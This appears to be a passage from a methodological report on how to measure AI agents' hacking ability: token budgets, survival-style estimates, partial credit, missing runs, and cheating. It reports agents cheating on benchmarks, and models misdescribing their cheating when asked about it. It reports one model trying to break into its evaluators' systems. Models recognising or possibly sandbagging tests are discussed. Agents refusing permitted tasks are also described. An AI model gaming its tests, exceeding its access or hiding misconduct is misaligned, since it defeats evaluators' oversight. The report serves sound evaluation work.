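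McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, later compared token budgets on seven benchmarks. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. But in software engineering, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on average. The researchers use the term "budget-censored lower bounds" for scores from tests where success is still rising at the limit. They recommend publishing a curve of success against budget, because readers can't tell from a single score whether success had levelled off.

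Seah and colleagues found much less benefit. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed runs. The transcripts suggest this was because Model E often kept running after it had stopped making progress. In 55% of its runs, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it issued an identical command at least three times in a row.

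The two findings are compatible. Seah and colleagues tested two openly released models and doubled the budget once. AISI and Irregular tested the leading models of late 2025 and raised the budget much further. Even under AISI's logarithmic pattern, one doubling would improve results only modestly. Seah and colleagues' test does show that a high share of runs ending at the limit is weak evidence that the limit caused the failures. To find out whether it did, evaluators have to raise the limit.

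A non-security benchmark from October 2026 by Sonthalia and colleagues tests whether agents can find an efficient way to process very large files, for example by training a small model. Of 60 runs, 21 ended when the agent used up its 5 million tokens. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 with the same stated budget but did not stop agents that exceeded it. In the original 60 runs, 48 scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it handled items one at a time. When the repeats replaced the original 21 runs, 47 did.

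The budget therefore explained almost none of the overall shortfall, but it mattered a lot for some models. On the task of detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on another task. Some of these changes may be luck, since the agents restarted from scratch and each average covers only two runs. Still, concluding that the limit made no difference would have badly misled a reader interested in Opus 5.

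An evaluator can study smaller token budgets without new runs by taking finished transcripts, noting how many tokens each success needed, and counting how many would have succeeded under a lower limit. Seah and colleagues did this for limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens and found that both models had mostly stopped improving before 1 million. The method can't show what would have happened above the original limit. Its results are also reliable only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a lower limit, which is doubtful if the agent knows its budget and paces itself.

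### Choosing and comparing limits

A limit can also change which model looks better. Kassianik and colleagues limited the cost of each run without telling the agents about the limit, and counted runs that exceeded it as failures. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per run. When they rescored the same transcripts as if the limit had been $0.80, its score fell to 76.1%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8's score with the $2.10 limit.

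A dollar limit lets a cheaper model do more work. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 145 tool calls per run, and Opus 4.8 about 24. Such a limit is fair for comparing what an attacker gets for the money, but it is a poor way to compare skill, and a price cut could change the ranking even if neither model had changed.

Very tight limits can make a ranking almost impossible to interpret. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested models on parts of Cybench tasks, allowing one attempt and five steps per part. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest public models, solved 29.2%, while a model from Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics, solved 56.1%. The result may well be accurate for five steps, but an attacker would rarely have to stop there.

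A larger budget doesn't help with every kind of security work either. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents investigate past attacks by searching a company's logs. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Careful searching seemed to matter more than additional reasoning for this kind of defensive task.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget this cost is very high, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows and eventually rises again, when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many successes for little money. It can be too low for estimating the worst case, because an attacker determined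 to get into one particular network may keep paying long after the cost per success has started to rise.

The right limit also changes as tests get harder. According to Help Net Security, the median run in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have stopped at least half of its successful runs before they finished.

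AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI calculated from such estimates that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

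A trend like this needs the same conditions for old and new models. If AISI had raised the budget every year, part of the apparent progress would have come from the budget. AISI also needs the limit because recent models succeed too often without it to calculate a horizon, which requires tasks long enough for the model to fail at. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the limit, so the tasks are becoming too easy to measure new models either way.

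AISI states that the limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. It may also understate the rate of progress, because newer models benefit more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues suggest comparing generations at equal budgets across a wide range, which would show both the trend and the part that a low limit hides. The figure at 2.5 million tokens is the wrong one for judging how dangerous a model is today.

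### Combining runs with different limits

Evaluators often can't give every run the largest token budget. AISI's chart for The Last Ones averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens for some models, but only five from there to 100 million. AISI marks this change on the chart, which is useful because the average after that point covers a different group of runs. If the five longer runs had completed fewer steps than average by 10 million tokens, the line could drop there, even though an agent cannot lose completed steps.

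The same problem arises with success rates. Suppose there are 15 runs at the same task. Ten have a limit of 10 million tokens, and three of those succeed. The other five have a limit of 100 million, and two succeed, both after using more than 10 million. What is the chance that a run succeeds within 100 million tokens?

Pooling all 15 runs gives five successes, or 33%. This is too low, because it treats the seven short runs that had not succeeded by 10 million tokens as if they had continued to 100 million and failed. Using only the five long runs gives 40%, which is unbiased but leaves out the other ten runs, including all three early successes.

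In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that medical researchers often use when patients leave a study early. Applied to agents, the Kaplan–Meier method uses each run for as long as it lasted. All 15 runs were under observation up to 10 million tokens, and three succeeded, so 12 of 15, or 80%, had not yet succeeded. Only five runs continued from there. Two succeeded and three did not, so the chance of still having no success at the end of this stage was 60%. Multiplying the two stages gives the chance of no success at all:

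12/15 × 3/5 = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The estimated success rate is therefore 52%. Another way to get the same answer is to assume that the seven interrupted runs would have succeeded at the same 40% rate as the five that continued. They would then have added 2.8 successes to the five observed, making 7.8 out of 15, or 52%.

The estimate relies heavily on that assumption. Without it, the runs show only that between five and 12 of the 15 (33% to 80%) would have succeeded. The estimate also relies on only five long runs. If one of them had turned out differently, it would have been 36% or 68%.

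Researchers have begun to apply this kind of analysis to agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves for the step at which an agent first makes a particular choice, and treats agents that do not make that choice within 20 steps as censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats the number of interactions an agent needs to succeed as censored by its budget, and calculates upper bounds for that number.

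The method fails if the evaluator chose which runs to continue based on how they were going. If the five long runs were the most promising ones, they would be poor evidence about the other seven, and 52% would be too high. The limits should therefore be assigned in advance or at random. The long and short runs must also use the same tasks, model version and scaffold. It is also a problem if the agent knows its limit, because it may take more risks in a short run than in the early part of a long one. Agents do have this information in some tests. In the experiment in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), some coding agents received a running count of their remaining tokens, while others received a meaningless message of a similar kind for comparison.

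Runs in which the agent gives up need separate treatment. Suppose that in two of the seven short runs in the invented case, the agent gave up shortly before the limit of 10 million tokens. The ordinary calculation would count them as interrupted runs with a 40% chance of success, although they had no chance. Three runs had succeeded and two had ended for good, so only ten of the 15 could still succeed. The estimate becomes 3/15 + (10/15 × 2/5), or 47%.

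In statistics, a competing risk is an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this idea to language models that solve mathematics problems under a token limit, with a wrong final answer as the competing risk. In three attempts at the same question, one model answered correctly after 1,478 tokens, answered wrongly after 3,032, and was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096. Jiang and colleagues estimate the chance of each outcome at every token budget. They also warn against reporting accuracy only for finished answers, because the set of attempts that finish changes with the budget.

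How much this matters depends on the rules of the test. In the AISI evaluation with 6,390 transcripts, a wrong string did not end a run and the scaffold prompted idle agents to continue, so few runs could end early in failure. In a test that gives agents a tool for giving up, such as the one by Seah and colleagues, the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate could be far too high.

No version of the method can estimate success rates at budgets above the longest limit. Even if runs were still succeeding at 90 million tokens, the curve ends at the limit of 100 million, and a report should make no claims about larger budgets.

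### Credit for part of an attack

Cyber ranges are expensive to run and full successes can be rare, so evaluators also measure how far each agent got. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The agent starts with access to a simulated company network and a standard set of hacking tools, and its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To get there, it has to find the machines on the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software.

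Step scores can show progress that success rates miss. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026. The best run completed 22 steps, but none finished the cyber range, so every model had a success rate of zero. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A defender who saw only the success rates would have had no warning before Mythos Preview completed the range in April.

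Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs. There are several problems with describing this as completing 69% of the attack.

Three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The overall average of 69% therefore does not describe a typical run. A company facing this agent would have lost its database in three cases out of ten, and in the other seven the attack would have stopped somewhere around the middle.

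The later steps also take longer. For the earlier run that reached step 22, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole range. By that measure, the run had covered 43% of the work. AISI's more recent estimate for the whole range is 20 hours, so it is uncertain how much work remains.

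An agent can complete most of the steps in an attack without doing most of the damage. An intruder who has stolen some passwords but can't reach the database may have caused harm, but not the harm the range was built to test. Whether completing 22 steps is worse than completing ten depends on which steps they are, and an average doesn't show that.

An agent faces a step only if it has completed the ones leading to it. If seven of ten runs get stuck at the same point, the evaluator has only three observations of everything after it, and a low score for the later steps would mostly reflect the earlier obstacle. Reports should therefore state how many runs reached each major stage and how many got through it. Suppose ten runs reach a stage that requires reverse-engineering a program, three get through, and all three then steal the database. The report should record the theft as succeeding in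 three runs out of three, not three out of ten, because it is unknown whether the other seven could have stolen the database had they reached that stage.

Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment, has seven steps. In the study up to February, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of them. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections in April, so its failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial controls. A later version of the model completed the range.

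An evaluator who wants to measure an agent's skill at attacking industrial controls could start some runs after the IT sections, with the access an attacker would have gained there. Those runs would test that skill directly, but they couldn't show how often an agent would complete the whole attack. The report would therefore need results from both these runs and full runs, and should not average them together.

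### Runs with no result

Some runs produce no outcome. Suppose an evaluator starts 12 runs, three crash because of a server fault, and the other nine succeed. "Nine out of nine" is true, but it describes only the completed runs. The success rate for all 12 would have been 75% (9/12) if the three crashed runs had failed and 100% if they had succeeded, so it lies somewhere in that range, whatever caused the crashes.

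The main advantage of these bounds is that they require no assumption about why runs are missing. They cover only the 12 runs that the evaluator started, so they don't include the additional uncertainty about how well those runs represent the agent's usual performance.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing runs, so evaluators have good reason to keep that share small. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs of the Zero Energy test and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one other run short. The bounds are 92% and 100%, a gap of about eight points, so the missing run hardly matters.

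If there is good evidence that a fault was unrelated to the agent, the rate among completed runs is a reasonable best estimate, and a report can give it alongside the bounds. The evidence should be specific, such as a server log with the time of the failure, rather than a bare statement that the fault was unrelated. It also helps to say how far the missing runs had got, since an agent that had completed 30 of 32 steps was more likely to succeed than one that had just begun.

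Repeating the missing runs is usually better than estimating their results. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single model reply exceeded their 90-minute limit, so their final data have no gaps of this kind. An evaluator who does this must repeat all affected runs, however well or badly they were going. Repeating only the disappointing ones inflates the success rate, because the agent gets a second chance after bad luck but keeps the benefit of good luck.

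Evaluators sometimes discard runs on purpose, for instance when they find a mistake in the settings. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* handles this well. Its researchers changed some settings after eight runs had started, discarded those runs without looking at the results, and reported doing so. The results therefore can't have influenced the decision to discard them. Without this disclosure, readers wouldn't have known that any runs were missing, or would have had to trust that the missing runs were harmless.

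### The run accounting a report should give

Published evaluations often omit even the limits set on each run. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, for five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They found no token budget in 69% of them, no time limit in 77%, and no limit on turns or on cost in 93%. More than half did not state how many times each model attempted a task. None of the five benchmarks covers security, but some of the sources come from developers who also publish security results.

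A report should begin by listing every limit on a run: tokens, turns, time, cost and the number of answers the agent could submit. It should say whether the token count includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, and whether the agent was told its budget. It also needs both the budget for each run and the number of runs, because the total alone is ambiguous. On a set of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that one run of 10 million tokens succeeded 66% of the time, while ten runs of 1 million each produced at least one success 72% of the time.

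The report should next state how many runs the evaluator planned, started, discarded and repeated, and how each one ended. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of coding agents, sorts all its attempts into success, time limit, step limit, wrong answer, and other or missing. On one benchmark, the researchers had to infer afterwards that some runs had hit the time limit, so it is better for the scaffold to record the reason when a run stops.

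The table shows such an account for an invented test with 40 runs on one cyber range, each with a budget of 50 million tokens.

| How the run ended | Runs | Success within 50 million tokens? | Could it have succeeded with more tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 18 | Yes | Already did |
| Agent gave up or stopped with a wrong answer | 6 | No | Not in that run |
| Agent refused | 2 | No | Not in that run; skill untested |
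| Reached the token limit | 9 | No | Unknown |
| Technical fault | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evaluator stopped it | 2 | Unknown | Unknown |

A careless or selective writer could report the success rate of these 40 runs as 45% (18 of 40), 51% (18 of 35, excluding the five runs interrupted by faults or by the evaluator) or 69% (18 of 26, also excluding the nine that reached the token limit). The 69% is the least defensible, because an agent would score better the more often it ran out of tokens. The success rate within the stated budget is between 45% and 58%, depending on how the five interrupted runs would have ended. With a larger budget, the nine runs that reached the limit might also have succeeded, so the upper bound rises to 80%.

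## Whether a recorded success or failure was genuine

A run can finish normally and still get the wrong score. Most scoring programs check one thing, such as whether the agent submitted the right string or whether a server has stopped responding. An agent may pass that check without the skill being tested, or have the skill and fail for an unrelated reason. The table lists the main causes of these errors.

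| Cause | Which way the score moves | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the answer instead of solving the task | Attacking ability looks too high | A web search, a leaked file, or a correct answer with no work leading to it |
| The agent satisfies the scorer by another route | Attacking ability looks too high | A solution unlike the intended one, or one that also works on a target without the weakness |
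| The task or its scorer is broken | Ability usually looks too low; resistance looks too high if the attack never reached the agent | Error messages, correct answers marked wrong, tasks that every model fails |
| The agent refuses | Ability looks too low; resistance looks too high if the scorer counts refusing as resisting | Refusals in the transcript, or very few tool calls |
| The agent recognises the test | Resistance usually looks too high; ability can move either way | Remarks about being tested, or different behaviour in a more realistic setting |

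### Cheating in CAISI's past evaluations

In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice, so that the solution undermines the measurement. An agent can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule or meaning to deceive anyone.

Cheating by agents can be divided into two categories. In "solution contamination", the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing what the task intended.

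People have posted walkthroughs of many Cybench tasks online, and agents with internet access found some of them. CAISI identified four successes by solution contamination, three by GPT-5 and one by the older o3, which made up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, 0.1% of transcripts contained a success by solution contamination and 0.2% contained a success by grader gaming. In one case of grader gaming, the agent disabled the check that exposed the bug instead of fixing the bug.

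The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability to cause some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Some agents overloaded the server without using the vulnerability, and the scoring program recorded a success because the server was down.

These rates are lower bounds, because people confirmed every reported case but the search tool may have missed others. They are also shares of all transcripts, so the share of successes that were false is higher. If 20% of runs on a benchmark were recorded as successes and 4.8% of all runs succeeded by cheating, nearly a quarter of the successes would be false. The CVE-Bench cases came mostly from a few of the 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loophole, so repairing those tasks might remove most of the problem.

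Every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task. Some did so in most of their runs, but no model ever guessed correctly.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* attributes some of the cheating to CAISI's own instructions. The prompt for Cybench did not forbid looking up walkthroughs, and the one for CVE-Bench did not say that the agent had to use the specified vulnerability. Other rules were too strict, such as a ban on looking up any further information about a vulnerability, even though human researchers routinely download the source code of the software they study. When rules are unclear, a benchmark partly measures how readily each model ignores or stretches them. CAISI has rewritten the rules, and its cyber tests now let agents install software and visit only approved websites.

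A scorer can also check how the agent got its result. OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes two benchmarks that do this. In ExploitGym, the agent must retrieve a hidden string, and a second agent must confirm that the first used the intended vulnerability. SEC-bench Pro runs the agent's attack on both the vulnerable program and a repaired version. If the attack crashes both, it probably didn't depend on the repaired bug.

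Similar checks can work when the target is itself an AI agent. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated attacker that is allowed to read the target's source code while planning. An attack counts only if it goes through a channel open to a real attacker, such as an uploaded file, and a separate program, rather than the attacking agent, confirms the damage.

### Attempted cheating in five recent models

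AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers capture-the-flag tasks. AISI says an agent cheats when it tries to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI counts both successful and failed attempts, so its rates are not comparable with CAISI's.

All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

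A language model read the record of each run and labelled the run and the individual actions in it. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed. These rates are also lower bounds.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Small differences between models deserve little weight. In earlier AISI figures, given in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (15% against 12%), but in the July figures the order is reversed. Changes to the monitor may explain the reversal.

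AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its reported results includes a success by cheating. A rate of 14.1% therefore doesn't mean that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's published scores.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but said it was allowed, possibly because it had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators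 therefore have to check an agent's actions as well as what it wrote about them.

In one case, AISI had misconfigured the task so that no legitimate solution existed. The agent, which OpenAI identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol, ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage. A score of zero on this task would be no evidence about the model's skill at the intended hacking, but the transcript is important evidence about how the model behaves when it can't succeed within the rules.

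### Failures caused by the test

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for four kinds of flaw: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, had all four. In one task, the scorer accepted "blue" as the colour of a line but rejected "light blue". In others, the answer was visible in the program that drew the chart, so the agent could submit it without running the analysis. These flaws lowered some scores and raised others. Even if the errors had cancelled out in the average, the results for the affected tasks would still have been wrong.

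Some successes are hard to classify as genuine or not. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a program using a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training. The human grader was unsure whether this was a clear flaw or a fair use of public information, and recorded it as a potential flaw. Using the key seems fair if the question is whether the model could attack this program, but the run is poor evidence that the model could find an unknown key in another program.

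An agent's refusals can lower its score even when the task has no fault. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a model that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found the agent declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so they had a language model sort the transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, complete refusal, and indirect refusal, in which the agent avoids the task without saying so. The language model chose the right group for 99% of the 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled by hand.

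While checking the results, Dubois and colleagues found that some agents had abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty, and they classed these cases as indirect refusals. But such a claim can be true, as it was for AISI's misconfigured task, so an evaluator should check whether the task can be solved before deciding whether the agent refused.

OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-5.4 on one set of biology questions, 65% if refusals count as wrong and 83.8% if they count as correct. The model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so its real ability lies between the two scores. The same method would work for hacking tasks, but the range would often be wide, and for a model that refused every task it would run from 0% to 100%.

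### How reliable transcript review is

A large evaluation produces far more text than people can read. Dubois and colleagues suggest that human reviewers start with the most suspicious transcripts, such as successes that took very few steps, or failures on easy tasks by an agent that solved harder ones. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that can help reviewers find the important passages by turning a long transcript, for example from a cyber range, into an outline of the agent's activities with links to the original text.

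Automatic reviewers are much worse at finding shortcuts and broken tools than at finding refusals. Mohl and colleagues compared two of them with human graders. A reviewer based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the transcripts in which the human graders saw clear access to the answer, and one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. For broken tools, the figures were 74% and 17%. The human grades may also contain mistakes, because some flaws are hard to spot in a long record of commands.

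Security tasks are particularly difficult to review. The automatic reviewers flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for access to the answer, probably because hacking normally involves looking for information that the owner meant to keep secret. CAISI had similar false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks and found that its reviewers became significantly more reliable when given the intended solution. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three language models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The reported cases had an average rating of at least 5.

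A review that finds no flaws is informative only if it covered enough transcripts and was good enough at finding flaws. Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of flaws and an automatic reviewer catches 50%. They calculate that people would then have to read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, and an automatic reviewer would have to read about 120. A review also can't find a flaw that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as a mistake hidden in the scoring program.

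Readers need to know how many transcripts people and software reviewed, whether the reviewers had the intended solutions, and what share of known cases the method caught, so "we reviewed the transcripts" is too vague for a report. CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts, or a representative sample if the rest must stay private. Because SWE-bench transcripts were public, outsiders were later able to measure the effect of a loophole that was unknown when the scores came out.

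### When a model recognises the test

If an agent suspects that a strange email is part of a test, it may ignore instructions that it would have followed in a real inbox. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model may appear more cooperative and honest in a test than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that it has to look safe to be released. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI notes that a model may also behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment, so an agent might attack a real network more readily if it thinks the network is simulated.

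Some evaluators now limit their conclusions because models may recognise that they are being tested. AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage research on AI safety and found no confirmed case of unprompted sabotage. A second test put the model in situations where sabotage had already begun, and the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. The model showed signs of recognising the test in 3.2% of runs in the first test and 9% in the second. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI said this limits confidence that the low sabotage rates would carry over to real use.

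*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a stronger statement from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of early versions of the model. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) without substantial further experiments. Both statements concern alignment, but the same caution should apply to a report that an agent resisted every prompt injection while often remarking that the emails looked like a test.

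Counting such remarks may miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, but Apollo warned that Sol may be less aware of tests or may just show its awareness less. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words. A model can also misunderstand what a test is for. Sol did so completely in about 70% of samples in one of Apollo's assessments, so a model that tries to please the evaluators may not change the score in the direction they expect.

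Comparing the test with a realistic setting is more informative. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol fairly often reasoned about how it was being tested or graded in some evaluations, but very rarely did so in simulations of ordinary use. To check a prompt injection test, an evaluator could put the same attacks into an artificial inbox and a realistic one. If the attack success rate is much higher in the realistic inbox, the artificial one made the agent look too secure.

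### How to score a run that cheated

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The scoring program records 60 successes, and a review of the transcripts finds that 12 of those successes came from cheating.

If the 12 count as successes, the rate is 60%. This figure measures how often the agent produced a result that the scorer accepted. It is relevant to real attacks only if the shortcut would also work outside the test. Overloading a server can do real harm, but looking up a walkthrough wouldn't work in a real attack because companies don't publish instructions for breaking into their own networks.

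If the 12 count as failures, the rate is 48%, which measures how often the agent solved the task within the rules. It may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it.

Excluding the 12 runs in which the agent succeeded by cheating leaves 48 successes in 88 runs, or 54.5%. This rate is a good estimate of performance without the loophole only if the excluded runs would otherwise have gone like the rest, which is doubtful if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck.

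The result also depends on which runs the evaluator excludes. Suppose the agent tried to cheat in ten of the 40 failed runs. Excluding every run in which it tried to cheat, successfully or not, leaves 48 successes in 78 runs, or 61.5%. This is higher than the agent's score would be if the runs in which it succeeded by cheating were counted as successes.

CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically scoring them as failures when they are common. With either rule, the report should give the counts (here 48 legitimate successes, 12 successes by cheating and 40 failures) so that readers can calculate the success rate under other rules. An evaluator can do better still by closing the loophole and repeating every run on the affected tasks, not just the 12 that succeeded by cheating.

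The choice of rule made a very large difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon at 50% reliability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there were over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the agent extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

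| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

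METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on the developer's own evidence than it would have if the test had succeeded. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

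OpenAI thinks the cheating may result from training that made the model more persistent. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who reports a fall in cheating should therefore retest the detection method on known cases from the new model.

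## How to state uncertainty about a success rate

Even if every recorded success is genuine, the success rate would probably change if the evaluator repeated the test. A confidence interval quantifies this uncertainty, but its width depends on whether the evaluator assumes a repeat would use the same tasks or new ones.

Suppose an agent attempts each of 20 hacking tasks many times, solving 12 of them on every attempt and never solving the other eight. Its success rate on these 20 tasks is 60%, with almost no uncertainty. But the evaluator has only 20 examples from which to estimate the agent's success rate on similar tasks, so a reasonable 95% interval for that rate runs from 39% to 78%.

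### The same tasks or similar tasks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all questions similar to them. A company rechecking a repaired email agent against a fixed list of known attacks needs benchmark accuracy. A claim about how well a model can hack requires generalized accuracy, because the concern is what the model could do to machines outside the test.

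To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each language model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

p is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The evaluator estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties together, using every answer from every model. The evaluator then averages p over the whole estimated spread, including difficulties that no benchmark question has, to get the generalized accuracy.

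Keller and colleagues tried this with 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, intervals from the usual formula (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions) were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Asking each question several times narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a well-supported claim that one model beat another on the test can be poorly supported beyond it.

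The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions, and an evaluator can check only some of them. None of the three benchmarks tests agents or security. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a related model for agents to 29,923 results from 54 language models and 13 scaffolds. A single agent's results on 20 hacking tasks may be too little data for such a model, in which case the evaluator will need to use a simpler interval.

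### Three ways to calculate an interval

The simplest case is a set of independent runs, each on a different task, that either succeed or fail. If a share p of n runs succeed, the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

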